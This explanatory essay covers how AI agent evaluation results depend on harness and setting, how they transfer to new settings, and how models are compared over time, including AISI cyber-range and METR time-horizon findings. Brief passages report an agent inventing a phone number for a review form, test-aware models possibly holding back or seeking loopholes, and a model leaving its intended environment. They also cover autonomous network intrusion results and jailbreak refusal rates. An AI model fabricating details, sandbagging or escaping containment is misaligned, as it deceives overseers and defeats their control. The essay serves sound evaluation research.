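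| Model | Basic context | Engineered context | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 98.44% | 52.13% | 46.31 |
| Mid-level | 49.79% | 0.54% | 49.25 |
| Strong | 48.98% | 0.84% | 48.14 |

The engineered context removed nearly 99% of the mid-level model's defects but only 47% of the weak model's. Yet the defect rate fell by almost the same number of percentage points in all three cases, so the scores nearly fit a simple formula that adds one number for the model to another for the setting. The figures are strong evidence that the setting matters, but whether they show an interaction between model and setting depends on how you measure the improvement. A buyer would care most about the remaining defects, which affect about 1 turn in 185 for the mid-level model and 1 in 2 for the weak one.

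The 10,000 turns are simulated. They came from test conversations with traps designed to make agents fail, and language models did the scoring. Bousetouane warns that the rates aren't forecasts of failure in production. The models were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, all far behind the current best. Bousetouane also works for the company that develops the testing software. The engineered context changed several things at once, so the study can't show which of them helped.

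Tests on code provide better evidence of an interaction. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models in two harnesses on three kinds of software task. On 300 repair tasks from the original SWE-bench Pro, the more elaborate harness, OpenCode, beat mini-SWE-agent by about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model and by 2.67 points with the strongest. The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where the agent must write a whole program from scratch. Weaker models gained little or nothing from OpenCode, but the strongest Qwen model scored 8.8 points higher with it on the full set of 200 tasks.

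Hu and colleagues suggest that repair follows a fairly fixed routine that strong models can manage without much help, while on more open-ended work only strong models can make good use of a complex harness. The repair result is less certain, because 2.67 points is only 8 tasks out of 300 and could be due to chance.

A single component can help in one setting and hurt in another. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave an agent a context window of only 20,480 tokens. When the harness shortened old tool results and intervened if the agent got stuck, complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. Hu and colleagues added context compression to mini-SWE-agent on ProgramBench, with a budget of 350,000 tokens. The scores of two strong models fell by 4.86 and 3.85 points, probably because the compressed history left out details the agents needed later.

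### Open-world evaluations

Some jobs are too long or too unusual to repeat 200 times. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing agents on a small number of long, realistic tasks, often in live systems. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and the evaluators study the agent's logs in detail instead of relying on an average score.

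In their first test, an agent built a simple app for breathing exercises and got it into Apple's App Store. It wrote and submitted the app in 45 minutes, for about $25. The whole test cost about $1,000, mainly because the agent kept checking for Apple's decision, which took ten days. The researchers had to step in once when the agent couldn't find its login details, a problem it should have handled itself. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form, and the researchers didn't notice until later.

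Their essay of the same title describes ten other examples. In one, Claude wrote a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run) for about $20,000. In another, it ran a small shop, and Wall Street Journal staff persuaded it to give everything away.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for experiments. It then wrote a paper, which one of the original paper's authors reviewed. The agents did all the engineering without help, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned promising ideas after small, weak experiments and answered criticism mostly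 by adding caveats. A test that scored only the engineering would have missed these problems.

Such small samples are weak evidence of reliability. If an agent succeeds in its only attempt, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. If it fails both of two attempts, the interval still extends up to 84%. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that differences between runs can be larger than differences between agents, so these tests are unsuitable for ranking models.

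The tests are also hard to repeat, since websites change and an agent may later find a solution online. Human help makes it less clear how much the agent did by itself. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their two experiments with another model and harness and saw similar failures, so a fault in the first harness is less likely to explain them.

Tarnbrook could use an open-world evaluation to see whether the agent can move an old part of its product to a new database, a job that might come up once a year. Tarnbrook would still need the larger trial to estimate how much time the agent saves on ordinary bugs.

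### Objections to testing one setting at a time

The work grows quickly with the number of settings. Three models, four harnesses and six customers make 72 combinations, and each new model adds 24 more. Hu and colleagues' study used more than 30 billion tokens of prompts. Evaluators who can't run this many tests may quote a result from one setting as if it applied to the rest, or test so few tasks in each that the results are too imprecise to use. If Tarnbrook divided its 200 bugs equally among eight product teams, each team's result would have a margin of error of about 20 points. It makes more sense to narrow down the list of models with general measures first, then test settings separately only where a different result would change the decision.

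Indexed results also go out of date. Kirgis and colleagues ran their main experiments on Claude Opus 4.8, and when they published the results they were already planning follow-ups with Opus 5 and Fable 5. Tarnbrook could check its acceptance rate every month and rerun a fixed set of bugs after each harness update. A rate outside the range found in the test would be a warning sign, perhaps a fall from 45% to 30% after an update. General ability scores go out of date too, since they also depend on the harness, but updating one profile takes less work than updating 72 separate results.

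A developer can also publish only the result from the setting where its product scored best. This can mislead buyers even if the product does equally well everywhere. Suppose the product's true success rate is 45% in each of eight settings, and the developer runs 100 tasks in each. The best of the eight results will average about 52% by luck alone. Buyers should be suspicious if the developer doesn't explain its choice of setting or if the score drops when someone repeats the test. The developer could prevent the problem by naming the setting in advance and publishing every result. Tarnbrook is safer running its own test, although the manager who proposed buying the agent may still want it to do well.

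Misuse is harder to deal with, because attackers choose settings that no deployer would specify. Tarnbrook's trial could go perfectly without revealing whether the same model, given other tools, could break into a clinic's network. Signs of this gap include every test leaving the developer's safety filter on, and an incident involving a tool that nobody tested. Evaluators can instead specify an attacker's tools and budget, but they have to think of the attack first. Kapoor and colleagues did this with their app, warning Apple four weeks before they published that spammers might soon use agents to submit apps in large numbers. A deployment test is unlikely to reveal an attack that nobody has thought of, whereas a sharp rise in a model's general abilities would at least give evaluators a reason to look for one.

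## Carrying a result from the test to another setting

People often need to know how a model would perform in a setting that nobody tested. A buyer who reads a developer's score may want to know how well the model would fix bugs at the buyer's own company. An official who reads that a model broke into a simulated network may want to know whether it could break into a hospital's. Both have to infer a result for one setting from a result measured in another, which is called transport.

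Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a result from one setting can justifiably be applied to another. They observed that researchers tend to list "threats", or reasons a result might not carry over, and seldom state the assumptions under which it would. They suggest that researchers do this because listing threats looks prudent and stating an assumption attracts criticism. But someone told only that a score of 60% "may not generalise" can't tell whether to expect 55% or 5% in the new setting.

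### Recomputing a score for a new mix of tasks

Their simplest example is a medical one. Researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

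P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all age groups z.

Here y is the outcome, and do(x) means that the researchers assign the treatment instead of observing who chooses it. P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P\* for those in New York. The first factor comes from the trial, while a census is enough to supply the second.

For an AI evaluation, the treatment is giving the model a task, the outcome is success, and z is the kind of task. The expected score in the new setting is the average of the test's success rates on each kind of task, weighted by that kind's share of tasks in the new setting.

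Suppose the 100 bugs in the repair agent's test were 60 clearly specified tasks and 40 vague ones. The agent fixed 48 of the clear tasks (80%) and 12 of the vague ones (30%), hence its 60%. At a company where only 20% of tasks are clear and 80% are vague, the expected score is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.

The company should expect 40%, although neither the agent nor its success on either kind of task has changed.

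The new figure is less certain than the old one because four-fifths of its weight falls on the 40 vague tasks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 52%. An evaluator who had known about this company in advance would have included more vague tasks in the test.

Reweighting can also reverse the ranking of two agents, as it did in the earlier example with two environments, so buyers need the success rate for each kind of task as well as the overall rate.

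### Which differences matter

The formula depends on the assumption that the success rate for each kind of task is the same in both settings. Pearl and Bareinboim show such assumptions in a selection diagram, which is an ordinary causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, plus an extra arrow pointing at everything that may work differently in the two settings. In the medical example, an extra arrow points at age but none points at the outcome, which represents the assumption that people of the same age respond alike in both settings. If extra arrows point at everything, the two settings have nothing known in common and no result carries over.

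For the repair agent, an extra arrow points at the mix of tasks. Whether another should point at success depends on how people work at the company. Suppose nobody was available to explain vague bug reports during the test, but an engineer at the company answers the agent's questions within minutes. The agent might then fix 60% of vague tasks, for an overall score of 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64. Or suppose someone did answer questions during the test, but the company runs the agent overnight, when nobody is awake to answer. If the success rate on vague tasks falls to 10%, the overall score is 0.24. In either case, the 30% from the test doesn't carry over, and reweighting clear and vague tasks won't give the right score.

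Evaluators can fix this by measuring what causes the difference. If they run the vague tasks both with and without someone to answer questions, and find success rates of 60% with and 30% without, they can treat the two as separate kinds of task. A company whose engineers can answer questions on half of the vague tasks should then expect a success rate of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.52.

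But the repair agent can turn a vague task into a clear one by asking good questions, so the share of tasks that are clear when it starts writing code depends partly on the agent. The company can't calculate that share from its old bug reports. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a medical version of this problem, in which the treatment changes a marker of the disease. The weights must then describe how common each level of the marker is among treated people in the new population. The company can avoid this problem simply by classifying tasks as they arrive, before the agent has asked anything.

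Another of their examples uses a proxy for age. Suppose the Los Angeles researchers recorded language skills instead of age, and New Yorkers have better language skills. If that is because New Yorkers are older, the researchers should adjust the result for the difference. If New Yorkers are the same age but learn faster, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. The data on language skills fit both explanations, so statistics alone can't show whether to adjust.

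Evaluators can easily make the same mistake because they tend to record what is easy to count. Suppose they sort bugs by the length of the report, and in the test the 60 long reports happen to be the clear ones. The company's support staff fill in a long template, so 80% of its reports are long but only 20% are clear. Reweighting by length gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, but the right answer is still 0.40.

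When nobody knows how the success rate will change, an evaluator can see how much this matters by letting the unknown rate vary from 0 to 100%. If the 80% success rate on clear tasks carries over and the rate on vague ones is unknown, a company with 80% vague tasks can expect an overall rate anywhere from 16% to 96%, a range too wide to be useful. A company with 10% vague tasks can expect between 72% and 82%, which may be precise enough for its purposes.

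### Passing tests and producing usable work

In software repair, the definition of success also differs between test and use, since maintainers don't merge every patch that passes a benchmark's tests.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, using a basic harness. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff reviewed its work on 15 of the tasks and judged that none of it could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 patches had passed all the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't properly do what the task required. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix such a patch, about a third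 of the time the original work took.

Four patches is a very small sample, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have strict standards that many companies don't share. On the other hand, METR chose tasks for which the original developer had written tests, and notes that these may be more clearly specified than most. A team with vaguer tasks and looser standards could therefore get fewer working patches but need to tidy each one less.

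METR's 2026 follow-up, in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed, is better evidence. It covered 95 tasks and five models, and it adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. METR mixed the AI patches with 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. The maintainers, who didn't know which were which, accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 points below the test score, compared with 35 points without it.

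Changing the mix of tasks can't correct for a different definition of success. The evaluator needs another factor:

share of usable patches = share that pass the tests × share of passing patches that maintainers accept.

This assumes that maintainers would reject any patch that fails the tests. METR checked that assumption on a small sample and found it nearly right. If the company in the example expects 40% of patches to pass, and its engineers accept half of those, it can expect usable patches for 20% of its bugs.

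Applying "half" to every model would be risky, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of METR's tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the share of patches that maintainers would merge barely rose, because many of the extra ones had poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed on 63, only three more than Opus 4, and improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 passed on 61 and wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models. Someone who knew only the test scores would have credited Opus 4 with progress that mostly came with Sonnet 4.5, and would have missed the weakness in GPT-5's code, which mattered to maintainers. All five models are also old, so a buyer should measure the second factor again for the model on offer.

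The gap may help explain a result from early 2025, when METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. The result was puzzling because the best models at the time could already solve 40 to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR says only that the gap makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

### From a simulated network to a real one

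In computer security, evaluators can rarely check whether a result holds in the new setting, because they can't attack real companies. Instead, they build simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and have to infer from results there what would happen on a real network.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest range so far. Zero Energy is the network of an imaginary company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no planted weakness for the model to find. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and gets no guidance beyond its objective, which is to obtain administrator access to the research systems.

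Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

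Twelve successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy give a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 100% for the success rate on that network. The interval does not apply to company networks in general, because the attempts sampled only one.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the conditions that AISI lists as limits. The table shows whether each would probably raise or lower the success rate against a real company.

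| Condition in the test | Likely effect in a real attack |
|---|---|
| Automatic protection on each machine, but no security team and no human or AI response to an intrusion | Lower success where someone is watching, especially as most runs took many hours |
| A fault in the router let the model reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines | Lower success for an attacker who has to get past those machines |
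| Some Windows protections were off, and the security updates dated from before September 2026 | Lower success against a company with better protection, little change for many others |
| A small network with no cloud accounts, real users or leftover old systems | Unclear, as staff and old systems offer more openings but cloud services have other defences |
| No human help, and a harness and budget that evaluators could still improve | Higher success for a skilled and well-funded attacker |

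The router fault gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended, so the runs don't show that the model could have got through the outer machines. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, which suggests that the fault alone didn't make the rest of the range easy.

AISI also tested the models with their safeguards off, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect use with safeguards on, as in the public product. Safeguards can have a very large effect. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in testing, GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for security professionals, responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, while GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks.

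AISI's 100% and the remaining 8.5% can't be combined to forecast how often a customer with bad intentions would succeed, because neither test measured a long attack with safeguards on. An attacker can try again, and ten independent attempts with an 8.5% chance each would produce at least one answer 59% of the time. But an attack like the one on Zero Energy needs cooperation over many hours, which is harder to get than a single answer and gives the developer more chances to notice. The 8.5% doesn't apply to someone who has the model without its safeguards.

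Some of AISI's result carries over much more easily. One success is enough to establish a generic capability, so the result shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over at least one well-defended network with no planted weakness, provided that it can reach the internal services and nobody intervenes. No row of the table undermines that claim, because it includes the conditions. A claim about the chance of breaking into a particular hospital depends on nearly every row, and more tests would be needed to measure the missing rates, for example with a team defending the range.

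### When a test understates ability

Most of these corrections lower the score, but correcting for a token limit can raise it, because the limit can hide an ability. AISI had already found this on an easier range, and Zero Energy is an extreme case. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the 2.5 million limit that AISI was still using for its estimates in February, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Even the fastest run cost about $50, nearly a third of the median cost, which suggests that it also used far more than 2.5 million tokens. With that limit, AISI would probably have recorded no successes.

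A result on one kind of hard target can also mislead people about another kind. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which a model has to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard and none of those rated Elite. A few months later, well-defended company networks proved to be within its reach. These results are consistent because finding a new flaw in one hardened product is a different job from taking over a network, where an attacker can choose among many machines and combine what it learns from each.

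Multiplying success rates for separate skills can also give too low a figure. In April, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks that each tested a skill in isolation. "The Last Ones", AISI's earlier range, requires 32 steps. If each step had an independent 73% chance of success, the model would complete all 32 about once in 24,000 attempts. It did so in 3 attempts out of 10. The 73% was correct for isolated expert-level tasks, but the steps in a real attack aren't all of expert difficulty, and an agent that fails at one can try again or go round it.

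METR's merge rates may understate ability as well, since the agents couldn't revise their patches. Many of the faults METR's first study found in the patches were ones a single comment might fix, such as missing documentation. A company whose engineers send patches back with comments could get more usable work than METR found, though it would have to count the engineers' time.

### Models that recognise a test

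All this assumes that the model behaves the same way on the same tasks in both settings. Newer models can often recognise a test, and they may act differently when they do. In a selection diagram, this is an extra arrow pointing directly at success, so changing the mix of tasks cannot correct for it. A model might hold back on a test of dangerous abilities, which would make its score too low, or it might work harder or look for loopholes because it expects to be graded. Evaluators can compare results on the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, such as an imaginary company with an unlikely name, but the comparison is less informative if the model still recognises the test without those signs. If the model could tell that it was being tested, a failure is weaker evidence that it can't do the task, though a genuine success still shows that it can.

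The description of the test setting can also be wrong, since at least one model under test has left the environment its evaluators intended for it.

### Checking whether a result has carried over

A selection diagram records assumptions but doesn't test them. An evaluator can test them by changing the setting one component at a time. Stormbreaker, a US Department of Energy platform for AI used in or against critical infrastructure such as power grids, has a method called "configuration transfer". The user varies one or more components, such as the instructions, tools or environment, and measures the effect in a controlled experiment. Suppose the new setting has a tool that the original test lacked. If adding the tool barely changes the success rate on each kind of task, the evaluator can probably ignore that difference. If the rate changes a lot, the evaluator has to mention the tool in the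 claim. Changing one component at a time can miss interactions, however, such as a search tool that helps only when the token budget is large.

The other way is to try the model in the new setting. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the British science ministry (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that tests in artificial environments give a limited understanding of real use. The government therefore held weekly sessions in which specialists used leading models to look for unknown vulnerabilities in its own public code. This works for defence, where the owner of a system can invite the test, but it is much harder to arrange for attacks.

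Such a check can be small if it focuses on the doubtful assumption. The company with the repair agent has most reason to doubt the 30% success rate on vague tasks, because its engineers answer the agent's questions. It could draw 30 vague bugs at random from its records, run the agent on them with an engineer available, and score the patches as the original test did. If the agent fixes 18, the rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 77%, so the 30% clearly hasn't carried over. The company can replace that figure with 60% and keep the 80% for clear tasks, which raises the forecast from 40% to 64%. If the agent fixes 10 of the 30, the old figure is still plausible, and the company has avoided repeating the whole evaluation.

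## Comparing models released at different times

The date is part of the setting too, so comparing last year's model with this year's is another case of transport. Suppose the company with the software-repair agent tested it in November 2025, and it fixed 60 of the 100 bugs. In November 2026, the company repeats the test with a newer model, and the agent fixes 85. Other things also changed during the year, so the newer model may not account for the whole 25-point gain.

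### What changes besides the model

The harness has almost certainly changed between releases. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement software engineers noticed between April and December 2025 came from the harnesses Claude Code and Codex rather than better models. METR found that neither harness clearly outperformed its own, which counts against this claim, at least for the two models and the kinds of task it tried.

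Evaluators also allow models more tokens than they used to, as AISI's growing budgets show. Fixing the budget in dollars doesn't make results comparable, because $50 buys twice as many tokens once the price per token has halved. An evaluator who wants to compare models from different years should record both the tokens used and their cost.

Leaked test items favour the newer model. If the bugs and their fixes went online in early 2026, a model trained in 2025 can't have seen them, but one trained in the summer of 2026 may have. Developers can gain an advantage even without the answers. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's data had only 14 tasks that take people one to four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and their topics were public. A developer could have raised its model's score a good deal by training it on similar tasks, perhaps without thinking of the test.

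Tasks that rely on live websites can get harder when a page moves or disappears, or easier when someone posts a solution. If the test compares models with people, the people may also differ from one release to the next. A company that compared its 2025 model with its own senior engineers and its 2026 model with newly hired contractors would see its AI appear to catch up with people even if it hadn't improved.

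The best remedy for most of these problems is to rerun the old model with the same tools, budget and websites as the new one. Unless the old model's weights are published, this is possible only while the developer still offers it, so an evaluator who expects to make comparisons later should try to include at least one model with published weights.

### Splitting the gain between model and harness

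Suppose the company can still use the old model and has kept a copy of the old harness. It runs all four combinations of model and harness on the same 100 bugs.

| | Old harness | New harness | Gain from the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 68 | 8 |
| New model | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| Gain from the new model | 10 | 17 | |

The total gain is still 25 points, but the split between model and harness depends on which changes first. Switching to the new model in the old harness adds 10 points, and the new harness then adds 15. Switching to the new harness first adds 8 points, and the new model then adds 17. Nothing in the data makes either split the right one.

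The difference between 17 and 10 is the interaction, the extra 7 points that appear only when the new model and the new harness are used together:

85 − 70 − 68 + 60 = 7.

The company could split these 7 points equally and report 13.5 points for the model and 11.5 for the harness. That is a reasonable convention for a summary, but no customer would gain 13.5 points by changing the model. A customer who already has the new harness would gain 17, and one still using the old harness would gain 10.

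With Bousetouane's healthcare and finance agents, whether there was an interaction depended on how you measured the improvement. Here there is an interaction either way. In the old harness, the new model cuts failures from 40 to 30, a drop of 10, or a quarter. In the new harness, it cuts them from 32 to 15, a drop of 17, or more than half.

A hundred bugs are enough to establish some of these gains but not all. If the four runs are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence intervals are about 13 to 37 points for the total gain, 5 to 29 for the model's 17-point gain in the new harness, and 4 to 26 for the new harness's 15-point gain with the new model. The model's 10-point gain in the old harness (−3 to 23) and the interaction (about −10 to 24) could each be zero. The company would need more than 600 bugs in each cell to distinguish a 7-point interaction from zero. Using the same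 bugs in every cell usually narrows the intervals, because the company can then compare the results bug by bug.

Running all four combinations doesn't reveal leaks, since the new model has seen the leaked fixes in both harnesses. For that the company needs fresh bugs, reported after both models finished training. Suppose that in the new harness the old model scores 68 on the original bugs and 67 on the fresh ones, while the new model scores 85 and 76. The two sets are about equally hard for the old model, so the new model's drop of 9 points suggests that it had seen some of the original fixes. On fresh bugs it leads by 9 points, not 17. (A drop of this size could also be chance with only 100 bugs in each set, so a careful company would collect more before accusing anyone.)

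### The same harness for both, or the best one for each

The obvious way to compare two models fairly is to test them the same way. HELM, a large benchmarking project, gives every model the same prompts. It acknowledges that other prompts would produce better results and might change the ranking, but it regards prompting as something users do.

Harding and Sharadin argue that testing models under the same conditions can be unfair, because those conditions can hold back one model more than another. Psychologists who compare species have long had this problem. A puzzle box with a small latch can test a monkey's reasoning, but a dog may fail to open it simply because it has no fingers. Developers use different designs and training data, so one prompt or harness is unlikely to suit all their models equally. Harding and Sharadin therefore recommend finding the conditions in which each model does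 best and comparing those results.

In the company's table the choice makes no difference, because both models do best in the new harness and the gap is 17 points either way. But if someone found an older harness, built for the old model, in which that model scored 74, the gap between the best results would be 11 points.

The argument is convincing for claims about the models. In practice, though, "best" means the best anyone has found, and engineers spend more time tuning harnesses for new models than for ones customers have abandoned. Comparing a new model in a well-tuned harness with an old model in a poorly tuned one overstates progress, so the evaluator should spend the same number of hours tuning the harness for each model and publish that number. A buyer who can't change harness should compare the models in the one they have and ignore the best results.

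### Keeping the same tasks

The simplest way to compare models across years is to keep the tasks the same. The Remote Labor Index does this with real projects from freelancing platforms. People compare the agent's work with what a human professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) cites it as an example of a benchmark that goes beyond the usual narrow tasks.

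When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The rise in the success rate from 2.5% to 41.3% is strong evidence that agents have become much better at these projects. Graders can become stricter or more lenient over a year, and harnesses have improved, but changes in grading alone seem unlikely to explain a rise of nearly 39 points. There are several correct ways to describe the size of the improvement. The success rate is about 16 times as high, the failure rate has fallen by 40% (from 97.5% to 58.7%), and the odds of success (successes divided by failures) have risen by a factor of about 27.

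Frozen tasks are useful only for a limited time. When the index stood at 2.5%, it could hardly distinguish between agents because nearly all of them failed nearly every task. SWE-Bench Pro V2 is already saturated, which means that the best models solve almost every task and the score has little room to rise. Between these extremes, a benchmark can be informative for a year or two if its answers don't leak. A set of freelance projects collected in 2025 will also become outdated if clients start doing the easier jobs themselves with AI, because the projects on freelancing platforms will change.

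### Linking many tests on one scale

No single test stays useful for long, so evaluators try to link old tests to new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, treating each benchmark as a single question. A model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and on the benchmark's discrimination, α, which is how steeply scores rise with capability.

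Suppose an old model took only benchmark A and a new model took only benchmark B, but a third model took both. Let α be 1 for both benchmarks and the difficulty of A be 0.

1. The old model scores 50% on A, so its capability is 0.
2. The linking model scores 88% on A, so its capability is 2.
3. The linking model scores 27% on B, which puts it 1 unit below B's difficulty. B's difficulty is therefore 3.
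4. The new model scores 73% on B, which puts it 1 unit above. Its capability is 4.

The new model is 4 units ahead of the old one, although they never took the same test.

The comparison depends on the linking model's two scores. If it had seen leaked answers to A and would otherwise have scored 73%, its capability would be 1, B's difficulty would be 2, and the new model would be only 3 units ahead. The linking model also has to take both tests with comparable harnesses and budgets. Its scores can't be close to 0 or 100%, where a small error in the score becomes a large error on the scale. And both tests have to draw on roughly the same mix of abilities. If A is mostly general knowledge and B is mostly programming, a linking model that is unusually good at programming will make B look easy, and every model tested on B will get a lower capability. Using many linking models reduces the error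 that one unusual model can cause, but it doesn't help if they are all unusual in the same way.

The real index has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks. Its zero and unit are arbitrary. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 because Epoch AI changed the scale. The index works because benchmark scores rise and fall together, even across subjects that seem unrelated. Epoch AI isn't sure why. There may be some general ability behind them, as with human intelligence tests, or developers may work on every subject before each release.

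People mainly use the index to judge the speed of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. The uncertainty range is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times.

A claim like this holds only if units are the same size throughout the scale, which is a strong assumption. In the example, if benchmark B separated models twice as sharply (α = 2), the same scores would put the new model 3 units ahead of the old one instead of 4. Epoch AI estimates α from the data, but must assume that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape.

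### Human time as the unit

METR's time horizon measures tasks in hours of human work rather than in an arbitrary unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method used before a November 2026 update. The tasks come from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and a set of short software tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

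METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals to attempt it as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. These professionals have about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks, METR has only an expert's estimate.

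METR then chooses a harness for the model and fixes spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. It runs the model six times on each of the test tasks and has people review any runs that look like cheating. Finally, it fits a curve of this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, the model has a 67% chance on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

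The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, which is usually much less. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't necessarily have an even chance of solving each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

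### Revisions and current values

METR has revised the measure several times as models outgrew it. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, which gave the same long-run doubling time of 196 days as the old set. By February, METR (2026) considered the new set nearly saturated.

The effect was easy to see in Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. To place the 50% point, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail about half the time, and it had very few of them. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human completion times for these long tasks were also the most likely to be guesses. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of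 recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones (METR, 2026). In May, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR responded to this with its November update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubled every seven months.

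In January, Cotra had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one in five chance of more than 40. A working week is about 40 hours, so progress was near the top of the range she expected. This comparison is rough because the forecast and the result used different sets of tasks.

### How much the human times matter

The weak point of the measure is its figures for how long people take to complete each task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in these times. METR's method leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for those failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

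The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too long by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

This no longer works if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If so, they would have finished those tasks sooner than the people who did the easier ones would have, so the long tasks would really be longer than METR recorded, and progress would have been faster than the published trend. The choice of people can change the recorded times a lot. METR's own engineers did some tasks from its codebase about ten times as fast as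 the people it had hired, a difference equal to about a year of progress at the current rate.

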